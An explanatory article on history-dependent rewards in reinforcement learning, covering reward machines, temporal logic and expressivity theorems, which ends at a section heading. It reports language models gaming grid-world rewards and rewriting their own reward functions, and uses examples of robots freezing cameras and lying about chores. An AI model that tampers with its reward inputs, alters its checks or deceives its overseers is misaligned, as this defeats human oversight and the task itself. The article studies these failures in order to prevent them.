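# History-dependent rewards and the incentive to tamper, manipulate and deceive

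## What does it mean for a reward to depend on history?

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. The system, usually called the agent, acts, the world around it changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Training makes the kinds of action that led to more reward more likely. Engineers train robots, game-playing programs and large language models this way. In most of the theory, the reward depends only on the situation when it is given. A history-dependent reward also depends on what the agent observed and did earlier in the same run.

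Safety researchers care whether a reward depends on history because agents trained on reward sometimes get it in unintended ways. An agent may interfere with the sensor that feeds the reward, or manipulate the person who gives it. Some of these tricks leave everything looking fine afterwards, so a reward computed from the present alone is the same as if nothing had happened. A reward that takes the past into account could be withheld in such cases, but it could also give the agent a reason to falsify evidence of what happened.

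### The loop, the return and the horizon

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook on reinforcement learning. At each time step, the agent is in a state s and picks an action a, and fixed probabilities govern the next state and the reward. "Markov" means that, given s and a, earlier states and actions don't affect those probabilities. An episode is one run from start to finish, a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an episode, and a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

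The agent's goal is to maximise the expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. Many versions use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 to make later rewards count for less.

Training also requires a rule for how much of that sum to credit to each action. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action a in state sᵢ with its immediate reward, r(sᵢ, a), plus the expected sum of all later rewards, and the agent picks the action with the highest total. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with myopic training, in which the agent maximises only r(sᵢ, a). The optimisation horizon is the number of steps of reward that count towards an action, including its own step, so a myopic agent has a horizon of one.

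A state-based reward is a function R(s, a) of the current state and perhaps the current action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) also lets it depend on the next state, but on nothing earlier than the current one. A history-dependent reward is a function R(s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, aₜ) of all the states and actions so far. If the agent gets only partial observations, such as camera images, these replace the states. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the reward that way and keeps the return as a plain sum of rewards. History-dependent rewards are also called "non-Markovian", and even simple tasks can involve them. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and has not had it yet.

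### A robot that can freeze its camera

Suppose a cleaning robot works in episodes of ten steps. A camera points at the floor, and at each step the robot gets a reward of 1 if the current image shows a clean floor and 0 otherwise. The floor starts dirty. Cleaning takes three steps, so the image shows a clean floor from step four onwards and the return is 7. The robot can also freeze the camera on a stored picture of a clean floor. This takes one step, so the image shows a clean floor from step two onwards and the return is 9. No later image shows that the camera was frozen. An agent that maximises return will therefore freeze the camera and leave the floor dirty.

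Now suppose the reward depends on the whole record of the episode, including a log of every command the robot has issued. Under the new rule, the robot gets a reward of 1 for a clean image only if the log contains no freeze command up to that point. Cleaning still gives a return of 7, but freezing at step one now gives 0.

Published experiments have studied problems similar to the frozen camera. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a set of small grid worlds. In several of them, the agent receives a visible reward while a hidden score measures what the designers wanted. In one, the agent should water tomato plants, but it can use a bucket to make every plant look watered. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put language models into text versions of the same worlds. In the tomato world, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, averaged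 13.26 points of visible reward but only 3.41 on the hidden score. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, an open-weight model, averaged 5.01 on both. The models had no training on the task and the prompts left out the goal, so some of GPT-5-mini's gap may be confusion. When Çağatan and Zhao told the Qwen model its goal in a different grid world, a boat race, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96.

The record helps the cleaning robot's designer only because the reward is computed from the current image, which does not show that the camera is frozen. The camera is still frozen at step five, as it was at step one, so the world does hold a trace of what happened. If freezing put a "signal lost" banner across every later picture, or if the reward could also use a status light on the camera, a state-based rule would be enough, such as giving no reward while the light is red. History matters only when the breach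 leaves no trace in the reward's current inputs, and it then substitutes for a sensor the designer does not have.

The breach also has to be somewhere in the record. Suppose the record holds the ten images and no commands. A rule could then refuse to pay when a dirty floor turns clean in a single step, since real cleaning takes three. But a robot that idles for two steps and freezes the camera on the third produces the same sequence as honest work, three dirty images and seven clean ones, and gets the same 7. No function of those images, however clever, can tell the two apart. (If the frozen frames match pixel for pixel and real ones flicker, a rule might catch that, but then the images did contain a trace after all.)

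### Why "non-Markovian" settles little

Any history-dependent reward becomes state-based if the state includes the history. Let the augmented state xₜ = (s₁, a₁, …, sₜ) be the whole record up to step t. Taking action aₜ appends aₜ and the next state to the record, with the same transition probabilities as before. Let R′(xₜ, aₜ) = R(s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, aₜ). R′ depends only on the current augmented state and action, so it is a state-based reward.

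Expanding the state to include the relevant history does not change the problem in substance. *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2012) describes a one-to-one match between possible runs of the original problem and possible runs of the expanded one. Matching runs have the same probability and the same reward, so every policy keeps its return and the best policy stays the best. Sutton and Barto call the Markov property "a restriction not on the decision process, but on the state", meaning that a designer who finds the property missing can usually restore it by adding more information to the state.

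Ordinary methods work again once the record is added to the state. The textbook-style survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy that depends only on the current state can be optimal when transitions and reward are both Markovian, and the augmented problem meets that condition. But the number of possible states grows exponentially with the length of the record. With two possible images and three possible commands (clean, freeze, wait), the robot's ten-step record could take 6¹⁰ forms, about 60 million. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) warns of this growth, and Abel and colleagues give it as a reason to doubt that general history-based rewards are a sensible target for learning. Most useful rules need far less than the full record, though. For the robot, one extra bit that records whether it has issued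 a freeze command yet is enough.

So the label "non-Markovian" doesn't by itself tell us what incentives a rule creates. The same rule is non-Markovian when the state is the current image and Markovian when the state is the image plus that one bit, but the robot's best plan is identical in both descriptions. A history-dependent rule can also encourage the wrong behavior. Suppose a rule gives a reward of 1 for each clean image only if the log *does* contain a freeze command. This rule depends on history as much as the repaired rule does, but under it freezing at once yields a total reward of 9, while cleaning yields 0.

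### Four choices that tend to run together

If the label does not settle the matter, we have to look at the details of the design. Discussions of history-dependent reward often confuse four of these details with one another.

The obvious difference is in the reward's input, which could be one image, ten images, or ten images with a command log. The content of the input matters as well as its length. As in the images-only record above, ten images can be less useful than one image and one well-chosen bit.

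The formula R(s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, aₜ) takes the true history as input by definition, but a real system has to rely on a record of it, such as a log file, the memory of a monitoring program, or a transcript that the agent itself wrote. The construction with augmented states implicitly assumes that each step is appended correctly, and that assumption fails if the robot can edit its command log.

People most easily confuse what the reward reads with how far back training assigns credit, because both involve looking back in time. A reward at step ten may read what happened at step one, while training credits that reward only to the action at step ten. The original robot shows the reverse, since its reward reads one image but training credits the rewards from steps two to ten to the freeze at step one. Under the original rule, with a horizon of two steps, freezing at the start is worth 1 and starting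 to clean is worth 0. With four steps the values are 3 and 1, and with ten they are 9 and 7. With a horizon of one step both are worth 0, because neither action changes the image until later. Myopic training therefore removes the incentive to clean the floor as well as the incentive to freeze the camera. If freezing raised the reward within the same step, myopic training would not remove the incentive to freeze.

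Assigning credit more finely is a separate issue. Çağatan and Zhao compared a training method that scores whole trajectories with one that also compares individual actions taken from the same state. In the two grid worlds they tested, the models settled on the same bad strategies with either method because they had hardly ever tried the good one.

The last choice is whether the reward depends on real outcomes. A designer can reward the robot based on what happened after it acted, or reward it at step one for starting to clean, because a supervisor expects this to lead to a clean floor. Farquhar and colleagues call such a forecast "approval" and insist that it must not depend on the observed consequences of the action. Approval gives a myopic agent a reason to begin a job whose benefits come later.

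The main methods in this area combine the four choices differently. A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that reads events as they occur and gives rewards on its transitions. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes it as keeping just enough memory to make the reward Markovian again. Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about sequences. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) uses it in one grid world to assign 100 points to "always not in the water" and 50 to "eventually at the goal". Process-based supervision rewards each step for how good it looks to a supervisor. A whole-trajectory judgement is a score that a person or model gives to a finished episode. The table shows each method in its usual form.

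| Method | What the reward reads | Who keeps the record | How far back credit flows | Do real outcomes count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Current events plus the machine's own state | The machine, fed by an event detector | Usually the whole episode | Yes, if the detector picks them up |
| Temporal logic rule | Events over the run so far | A monitor, fed by an event detector | Usually the whole episode | Yes, if the detector picks them up |
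| Process-based supervision | The current step, often with the steps before it | The supervisor, or a transcript partly written by the agent | One step or the whole episode | No |
| Whole-trajectory judgement | The full record of the episode | A log or transcript, often partly written by the agent | The whole episode | Only as far as the judge can check them |

The credit column matters most for process-based supervision, because rewarding individual steps does not by itself make an agent short-sighted. An agent can receive a reward at every step and still learn to maximise the total. Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary and myopic agents exactly the same step-by-step rewards, so that only the horizon differed.

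### Names for what can go wrong

Reward hacking, the broadest term, means getting high reward through behaviour the designer would not want. In Çağatan and Zhao's boat race, GPT-5-mini stopped going round the track and instead stepped on and off a single arrow tile, collecting the tile's reward each time. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts such cases into flawed rewards and environments with loopholes, but describes the border between them as fuzzy.

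Reward tampering is narrower, and means interfering with the process that computes the reward. The boat stepping on and off its tile isn't tampering, because the scoring works as built, though the designers built it badly. Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as outside the agent, which cannot change it at will. Tampering happens when that assumption is false. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) divides tampering into two kinds.

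Reward-function tampering changes the reward function itself. *RH-Detect* (2026), a collection of test cases for detecting reward hacking, includes a programming task in which a model replaces the checking function with one that always passes. Models can also tamper without being directly trained to. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses a 2024 experiment in which language models were trained on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks and then rewrote their own reward functions in under one percent of cases. The review cautions that such a series of tasks may not occur outside an experiment.

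Input tampering corrupts the information the reward function receives without changing the function itself. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver so that it appears to be at its destination, and then stops driving. The frozen camera is also an example of input tampering. Sweeping the dirt under a rug is harder to classify. On their account, input tampering means pushing the relation between the floor and the image outside the range the designer intended, and the designer may not have considered rugs when deciding what to intend.

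Manipulation and deception target people. Manipulation is influencing a person's beliefs, preferences or feedback, in ways they would not endorse, because doing so raises reward. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a recommender system that steers users into a long video series, which they keep watching because of the time they have already spent on it. They find no agreed definition of manipulation, though notions of it depend on incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They also connect manipulation to the horizon, since a recommender cannot get anyone addicted in a single step but might over many.

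Deception is causing a person or judge to hold a false belief because doing so raises reward, as when the robot tells its owner that it has mopped a floor it never touched. Deception overlaps with manipulation, but a recommender can manipulate people with posts that are all true. Deception also overlaps with input tampering. By freezing the camera, the robot tampers with an input even if only a program reads the picture, and it also deceives its owner if she looks at the picture and rewards the robot for what it shows.

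All of these involve a control incentive, which an agent has over a variable if it could raise its expected reward by controlling that variable. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) makes this precise by asking whether expected reward would change if a different action could influence that variable alone, while the agent otherwise followed its best policy. The paper also proves that, in a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, a control incentive over a variable is possible exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through the variable, to the reward. In the paper's example, a recommender chooses posts, the posts shift a user's opinions, and the opinions affect how often the user clicks, so a system rewarded for clicks may have an incentive to influence opinions.

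For the cleaning robot, the chain runs from command to image to reward, whether the robot cleans or freezes the camera. The chain remains when the reward depends on the whole record, because a clean image is still rewarded. The new rule changes which way of getting a clean image is rewarded, but the arrows alone cannot show that. Everitt and colleagues state explicitly in their tampering paper that a diagram can establish that an incentive is absent, but never that it is present. Carroll and colleagues point out that even when an incentive exists, the system may not act on it if it has too little data or training to find the rewarded behaviour.

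## What can a history-dependent reward express that a state-based one cannot?

A history-dependent reward can express nothing extra if the designer may put anything into the state, because a state that includes the whole history makes every such reward state-based. The question matters when the state is fixed, as it is for an engineer working with a given simulator or set of sensors. Abel and colleagues studied this case by imagining a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Bob's environment has finitely many states and actions, and Alice may use only state-based rewards.

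### Three ways to state a task

Alice can name a set of acceptable policies, making all others unacceptable. She can rank policies, with a few at the top, some to avoid, and indifference about the rest. Or she can rank trajectories, which are single runs of a fixed length. For example, she could rank runs that safely reach the goal within thirty steps, or at least reach a subgoal within twenty, above all others.

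A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if every policy in the set has the highest expected return from the start state and every other policy has strictly less. A looser version lets the acceptable policies differ in return as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable one. A reward expresses an ordering if the returns follow that order.

The paper's main theorem is that each of the three kinds includes tasks that no state-based reward expresses. This does not mean that every environment has such a task. If there is only one state, for example, Alice can always give 1 for the acceptable actions and 0 for the others. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates the theorem as if it held for every environment, which is too strong.

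### A counterexample with two states

The smallest interesting case has two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. Bob starts in s₀, and either action takes him to s₁. Alice's task is for Bob to use each action exactly once, in either order.

The example from Abel and colleagues can also describe honesty, though they do not discuss it. Suppose that in s₀ a cleaning robot either mops the kitchen (a₁) or skips it (a₂). In s₁ the owner asks about the kitchen, and the robot answers "I skipped it" (a₁) or "I mopped it" (a₂). s₁ contains the owner's question but no information about what the robot did. The two acceptable runs are the ones in which the robot answers honestly.

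Let the rewards be p for mopping, q for skipping, u for saying "I mopped it" and v for saying "I skipped it".

| In s₀ | In s₁ | Honest? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mop | "I mopped it" | Yes | p + u |
| Skip | "I skipped it" | Yes | q + v |
| Mop | "I skipped it" | No | p + v |
| Skip | "I mopped it" | No | q + u |

In s₁, if u is larger than v, the robot does best to say it mopped, whether or not it did, so skipping and lying beats skipping and admitting it. If v is larger, the robot does best to deny having mopped, even if it did. If u = v, an honest answer earns exactly as much as a lie. No choice of p and q in s₀ can change this. The two honest returns add up to p + q + u + v, and so do the two dishonest ones, so the honest runs cannot both earn more than the dishonest ones. Discounting only scales u and v, so the same argument holds with it.

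The problem goes away if the state in which the owner asks also includes one bit recording whether the robot mopped. Alice can then give a reward of 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. For the same reason, a state-based reward cannot express "always move in the same direction" in a grid world where the state is just the agent's position.

In another of the paper's counterexamples, Bob never reaches s₁, but Alice accepts only the policy that would take a₁ there. A policy that would take a₂ there produces the same run, so no reward, even one that depends on the full history, can distinguish the two.

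### What the algorithms decide

Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that take a complete description of a finite environment and a task, determine whether any state-based reward expresses the task, and return one if it exists. They first compute how often each policy visits each state and action, with later visits discounted. A policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so "this policy must beat that one" becomes a linear inequality with the rewards as unknowns. A standard linear programming solver then finds rewards that satisfy the inequalities or shows that none exist.

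This takes polynomial time in the size of the input, though a full ordering of policies can be exponentially long. If the rewards must come from a fixed finite list, a version of the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast way to solve it.

The paper applies the test to random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible, and the expressible share fell as the policies in a set became less alike. Alice also has to know which environment Bob will be in, because some tasks are expressible in each of several environments separately, but no single reward works in all of them.

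### How much a full history adds

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences each kind of reward can represent. They start from preferences over histories and over gambles between histories. Four conditions come from the classical utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: any two options are comparable.
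- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

When all four hold, each history h has a utility u(h), and the designer can set the reward at every step to u(after the step) − u(before the step). Over a run, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. So the four conditions are enough when the reward can depend on the full history.

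A state-based reward needs a fifth condition, which the paper calls temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, an event may shrink the difference in value between two continuations by a fixed factor, even to zero, but it may not reverse their ranking. The mopping robot breaks this condition because "I mopped it" is the better continuation after mopping and the worse one after skipping the job. A history-dependent reward doesn't need this fifth condition, but it still needs the other four.

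### Several objectives, risk and possibility

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines three families of tasks that people might want done. It requires a reward to reproduce a task's whole ordering of policies. A reward can easily make one fixed policy optimal by giving 0 for that policy's action in each state and −1 for any other. But training seldom finds the optimum in complex environments, so the ranking of the imperfect policies matters too.

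With several objectives, a state-based reward can express the combined goal if and only if the goal ranks policies by a weighted sum of the separate expected returns. "Maximise sales, provided the average honesty score is at least 0.9" is not a weighted sum, so a state-based reward cannot express it except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold.

A reward on the full record of a conversation can enforce a minimum honesty score within each conversation, but not a minimum average over all conversations, because no single conversation shows the average. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 ways of specifying objectives and proved a closely related limit. No function of the trajectory can express the aim of making some outcome at least, say, 50% likely while being indifferent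 to anything above that. If the outcome is rewarded at all, making it more likely always raises the expected reward, even above 50%.

Suppose a designer is averse to risk and prefers a reliable return of 5 to a coin flip between 11 and 0, although the coin flip averages 5.5. Economists model this by applying a concave function, such as the square root, to the return. The safe option is then worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that a second state-based reward can reproduce such a transformed return for all possible trajectories only if the transformation is a straight line, which leaves attitudes to risk unchanged. (The proof assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5, which is nearly always true in practice.) A history-dependent reward can express this preference, because the designer can give a reward at the end of the run equal to the square root of the total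 return.

The third family is what they call modal tasks, which depend on what could have happened as well as on what did. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state", which requires the agent to keep the option of returning but not to use it. An ordinary state-based reward can express a modal task in any one known environment, but no single reward can express it in all environments unless the task does not really depend on what is possible.

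### Rules of conduct

A state-based reward can enforce the rule "reach the goal without having misled anyone on the way" if the state includes the facts and a lie is recognisable at the moment the agent tells it. None of these papers discusses this rule, so applying their results to it requires inference. If the state at the goal does not record the path, the reward on arrival must be the same for honest and dishonest routes, but a state-based reward can still penalise a lie when the agent tells it. Alternatively, the designer can end the episode at the first lie, so that the agent never receives the reward for the goal. Bowling and colleagues allow the discount factor to depend on the event, and a discount of zero after a lie has the same effect as ending the episode. The rule then meets their fifth condition.

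A reward needs memory when an act is misleading only because of earlier acts. Examples include the robot's "I mopped it", breaking a promise, and making two statements that are harmless separately but misleading together. Most interesting dishonesty is probably of this kind. Some cases need more memory than others, and not every tool has enough. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) points out that standard reward machines are unsuited to tasks that require counting, because they are finite-state. They could not express a rule that the agent must issue as many corrections as it made errors, with no cap on the number.

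An absolute rule is harder still to express. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than every safe alternative. Such a preference violates Continuity, so no single-number reward can represent it, even one that depends on the history. Suppose the penalty for deceiving someone is 1,000 and a shortcut gains 1. The agent does best to take the shortcut whenever the chance of deceiving someone is below one in a thousand. Raising the penalty lowers that threshold but never to zero. The paper's alternative is a reward with two numbers, compared in order, so that the second counts only between options that tie on the first. But if every action carries a slightly different risk of misleading someone, there are no ties, and the agent ignores its actual job.

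These limits are more serious if reasonable goals break the four classical conditions. Bowling and colleagues treat the conditions as requirements of rational preference. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) disputes that for living things, whose drives often set a minimum to reach rather than a quantity to maximise. Minimum standards on averages can violate both Independence and Continuity. Many rules of conduct also look more like minimum standards, so the objection has some force for such rules too.

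### What the record of a run cannot show

Even a reward that reads everything that happened seems unable to express modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. A robot might walk through a door and spend the rest of the episode in the room behind it. The door locks behind it in one building but not in another, and the robot never tries the door. The two trajectories are identical, although the robot kept its ability to return in only one of them. Skalse and Abate prove their result on modal tasks for state-based rewards. This example suggests that it extends to any reward computed from the trajectory alone, since such a reward has to treat the two runs alike. Skalse and Abate also note that linear temporal logic, the most common logic for rules about sequences, covers only what actually occurs.

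A designer who knows the building can simply penalise entering that room. For unknown environments, Skalse and Abate sketch, but did not implement, an algorithm in which the agent also learns how well it could do at a side task, such as getting back to the start, and the reward uses that estimate.

Manipulation raises a similar problem, though this is again an inference from these papers. Suppose an AI adviser truthfully tells a customer that loan B is the cheapest, and she takes it. The adviser may have compared the prices, in which case it would have named another loan if that one had been cheaper. Or it may always name the loan with the highest commission, which today happens to be B. The transcript is the same word for word in both cases, so any reward computed from it is also the same. Honest persuasion differs from manipulation here in what the adviser would have said if the prices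 had been different.

A reward on trajectories can still favour the honest adviser over the second, because training compares expected returns over many customers. When B is not the cheapest, a reward based on whether the advice matches a price list will favour the honest adviser. Such cases must occur in training, and the prices must be in the record.

Sometimes even that fails. Suppose the adviser can send the true message "most people your age choose B". Some customers find this informative, while others feel shamed into agreeing and would object if they noticed. An adviser that can hear the difference in their voices could deliberately target the second group. If the record holds only the message and the signature, the honest and the manipulative policy can produce the same records equally often, in which case any reward computed from those records has the same expected value for both.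 Interviewing customers afterwards might record some of the difference.

### Expressing a rule is not the same as creating the incentive

All these theorems are about whether a reward exists that ranks behaviours correctly. Abel and colleagues explicitly set aside how the reward affects learning. A reward can rank honest policies highest while the agent never finds them, because training only reinforces behaviour the agent tries. Models in Çağatan and Zhao's grid worlds settled on bad strategies for this reason.

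The theorems also take the history as given, but a deployed reward must rely on someone's observations of it. Bowling and colleagues account for this by allowing the designer's preferences to depend on what the designer observes, which may differ from what the agent observes. The reward then ranks behaviours by the observations they produce for the designer.

Suppose the mopping robot's designer adds the missing bit and gives a reward of 1 if the robot's answer matches it, plus 1 if the bit is set to "mopped". Mopping reduces the robot's return by 0.2. If the bit is truthful, mopping and saying so yields 1.8, skipping and admitting it yields 1, and skipping and lying yields 0. Honest mopping yields the most, as the designer intended. But if the robot can set the bit itself without penalty, the same reward formula gives the highest return, 2, for skipping the kitchen, setting the bit to "mopped"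 and lying that it mopped.

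## How do reward machines and temporal logic turn a rule about the past into a reward?

The mopping robot's reward needed one bit of memory to distinguish an honest answer from a lie. Most rules need a little more. For example, "Bring coffee to the office without breaking anything" requires a record of whether the robot has picked up the coffee and whether it has broken something. A reward machine is a general way to build such a record. The designer lists the stages of a task and the events that lead from one stage to another, and the reward depends on the current stage and the latest event. Designers can draw the machine by hand, or write the rule in temporal logic and have a program build the machine from it.

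### The parts of a reward machine

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, start from a set of events that a program can detect, such as "the robot is at the office". In its simple form, a reward machine has five parts:

- U, a finite set of machine states.
- u₀, the machine state at the start of each episode.
- F, a set of terminal states, which end the episode.
- δᵤ(u, σ), the transition function. It gives the next machine state when the machine is in u and σ is the set of events that are true at this step.
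- δᵣ(u, σ), the reward function. It gives the number that the agent receives for that transition.

In the fuller form, the machine state selects a reward function over environment states and actions, so the reward can also depend on details such as how much force a robot uses.

A labelling function L(s, a, s′) takes the environment's state before a step, the action, and the state afterwards, and returns the set of events that occurred. A programmer usually writes it by hand. The reward machine receives no other input, so an agent that makes the labelling function return the wrong events gets the same reward as if those events had occurred.

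In Toro Icarte and colleagues' main example, a robot moves around an office grid. The reward machine starts in state u₀ and moves to u₁ when the robot reaches the coffee. If the robot then reaches the office, it gets a reward of 1 and the episode ends. If it reaches the office while the machine is still in u₀, it gets no reward and the machine stays in u₀. Stepping on a decoration breaks it and ends the episode with no reward. The reward for entering the office therefore depends on what the robot did earlier. A machine with a single state has no memory, and it can express any state-based reward.

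### Learning with the machine's state

An agent that sees only its position in the office can't behave well under this reward, because the best direction depends on whether it already has the coffee. So training uses the pair (s, u) as the state, where s is the environment state and u is the machine state. This is the augmented state again, with the history compressed into u.

Any standard algorithm can then run on the pairs. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the return from taking action a in the pair (s, u) and acting well afterwards. When a step gives a reward r and leads to a new pair (s′, u′), Q-learning moves the estimate towards r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′), where the maximum is over the next action a′. It keeps its usual guarantee of finding the best policy, given enough experience of every pair and action.

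The machine can also speed up learning. Suppose the robot enters the office before it has any coffee. Ordinary Q-learning learns only that this was a poor way to get coffee. An algorithm with access to the machine can also compute that the same step would have earned 1 if the machine had been in u₁. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this counterfactual experience. After every real step from s to s′, their algorithm computes the reward and next machine state that would have followed from each machine state, and learns from all of these as if they had happened. This is valid because the machine's state doesn't affect how the environment changes.

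One test used a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints. The robot had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points, and earned 1,000 points per lap minus a small penalty for force. With counterfactual experience, it averaged 9 laps by the end of training, over 20 runs. A second method, which learned a separate skill for each transition of the machine, reached about 6 because the robot ran at full speed to each point and overshot. The same underlying algorithm without either addition was no better than random after 30 million steps. But on another task, a straight run through a chain of checkpoints, learning separate skills worked best and counterfactual experience was unreliable. In that task, practising one stage rarely gave the robot useful experience of another.

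### Rules in temporal logic

Drawing a machine gets harder as rules accumulate, and it is easy to forget a transition. Linear temporal logic lets the designer write the rule directly. It adds operators about time to the "and", "or" and "not" of ordinary logic. Four of them cover most uses:

| Operator | When it is true at a given step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Next, X p | p is true at the following step | After a warning, stop at the next step |
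| Always, G p | p is true now and at every later step | The camera is never frozen (G not-frozen) |
| Eventually, F p | p is true now or at some later step | The robot delivers the parcel |
| Until, p U q | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that | No delivery until somebody signs |

"Until" in temporal logic is stricter than the English word. The formula "no delivery until somebody signs" is false if nobody ever signs, even if the robot never delivers anything. A designer who accepts that outcome has to add "or never deliver".

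The original logic describes infinite runs. Reinforcement learning mostly uses a finite-trace version, LTLf, in which "always" means up to the last step and "eventually" means by the last step. *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) notes that LTLf allows runs of any finite length and suits goals and safety constraints for tasks that end.

Every LTLf formula has an equivalent finite automaton, a machine that reads the events one step at a time and is in an "accepting" state exactly when the run so far satisfies the formula. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though Umili and colleagues say it is often small in practice.

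### A worked translation

Take the rule "eventually deliver, never freeze the camera", or F deliver ∧ G not-freeze. One way to find the automaton is to ask, after each step, what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. At the start, the robot still has to deliver and must not freeze the camera. Once it has delivered, only "never freeze" remains. Once it has frozen the camera, nothing can make the formula true. These three remaining obligations are the three states:

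- u₀: not delivered, never frozen (the start state).
- u₁: delivered, never frozen (the accepting state).
- u₂: frozen at some point.

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* turns the automaton into a reward machine by giving a reward of 1 in accepting states and 0 elsewhere. Each cell below shows the next state and the reward.

| Current state | Neither event | Deliver | Freeze | Both at once |
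|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | u₀, 0 | u₁, 1 | u₂, 0 | u₂, 0 |
| u₁ | u₁, 1 | u₁, 1 | u₂, 0 | u₂, 0 |
| u₂ | u₂, 0 | u₂, 0 | u₂, 0 | u₂, 0 |

In a ten-step episode, a robot that delivers at step four and leaves the camera alone earns 7, while one that freezes the camera at step one earns 0 whatever it does afterwards, because no transition leads out of u₂. A reward based on the current image could not give this protection.

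But a robot that delivers at step four and freezes the camera at step eight earns 4, although its run breaks the rule. The machine rewarded it for steps four to seven, when the rule was still satisfied. If the designer wants the return to match the formula exactly, the machine can give 1 on the move from u₀ to u₁, −1 on the move from u₁ to u₂, and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the return is then 1 for every run that satisfies the rule and 0 for every run that doesn't. (With discounting, a late freeze costs slightly less than the delivery earned, so it is safer to give the whole reward at the end.)

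The paper also treats safety rules more strictly than goals. Once the agent breaks a safety rule, the reward stays at zero or a fixed penalty for the rest of the episode, overriding the rewards from all other rules. In another version, events can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. "Eventually" then takes the highest value so far and "always" the lowest, which gives the agent feedback before it has fully succeeded.

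All of this assumes that the labelling function reports "freeze" correctly, which it may be unable to do from the camera's pictures alone.

### Boat Race

Boat Race, one of the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues, shows how a reward machine can remove an exploit. A boat moves on a ring of eight tiles around a wall, and four of the tiles have arrows pointing clockwise. The boat gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the arrow's direction, and loses 1 point at each of the episode's 100 steps. The designers want the boat to complete laps, and the hidden score is clockwise moves minus counter-clockwise moves.

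Every second tile has an arrow, so a boat doing laps enters 50 arrow tiles in 100 steps. A boat that keeps stepping on and off one arrow tile also makes 50 entries in 100 steps. Both earn 50 × 3 − 100 = 50.

Now suppose we number the arrow tiles 1 to 4 clockwise and give the machine four states, one for each tile that could come next. Entering the correct next tile moves the machine to its next state, and entering any other tile leaves the state unchanged. The boat gets 12 points for entering tile 4 when that tile is next, and still loses 1 point per step.

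| Reward | Laps | Back and forth on tile 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Published: 3 per arrow tile | 50 × 3 − 100 = 50 | 50 × 3 − 100 = 50 |
| Machine: 12 per four tiles in order | 12 × 12 − 100 = 44 | 0 − 100 = −100 |
| Hidden score | 100 | 0 |

The boat completes the sequence 12 times in 100 steps, since it first enters tile 4 at step 7 and again every eight steps. A boat going back and forth never gets past the first tile of the sequence. The designer could also give 3 points for each tile entered in order, to provide feedback sooner. The returns would then be 50 for the first boat and −97 for the second.

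The machine doesn't strictly require laps. After tile 1, the boat could go almost all the way round counter-clockwise and then enter tile 2 from the correct side. But that takes eight steps instead of two, so over the four tiles the boat would lose 32 points and earn 12.

Boat Race doesn't need memory, though. The designer could keep the published reward and subtract 3 points for stepping back off an arrow tile. This reward depends only on the current tile and the action, and it also gives 50 for laps and −100 for going back and forth. Memory is necessary if the reward can otherwise depend only on which tile the boat is on. The average reward over a lap is then the average over all eight pairs of neighbouring tiles, so at least one pair must have an average as high as the lap's. Whatever numbers the designer assigns, going back and forth between those two tiles is at least as good in the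 long run as sailing round. A machine that checks the order of the tiles can reward laps more.

### What agents do in Boat Race

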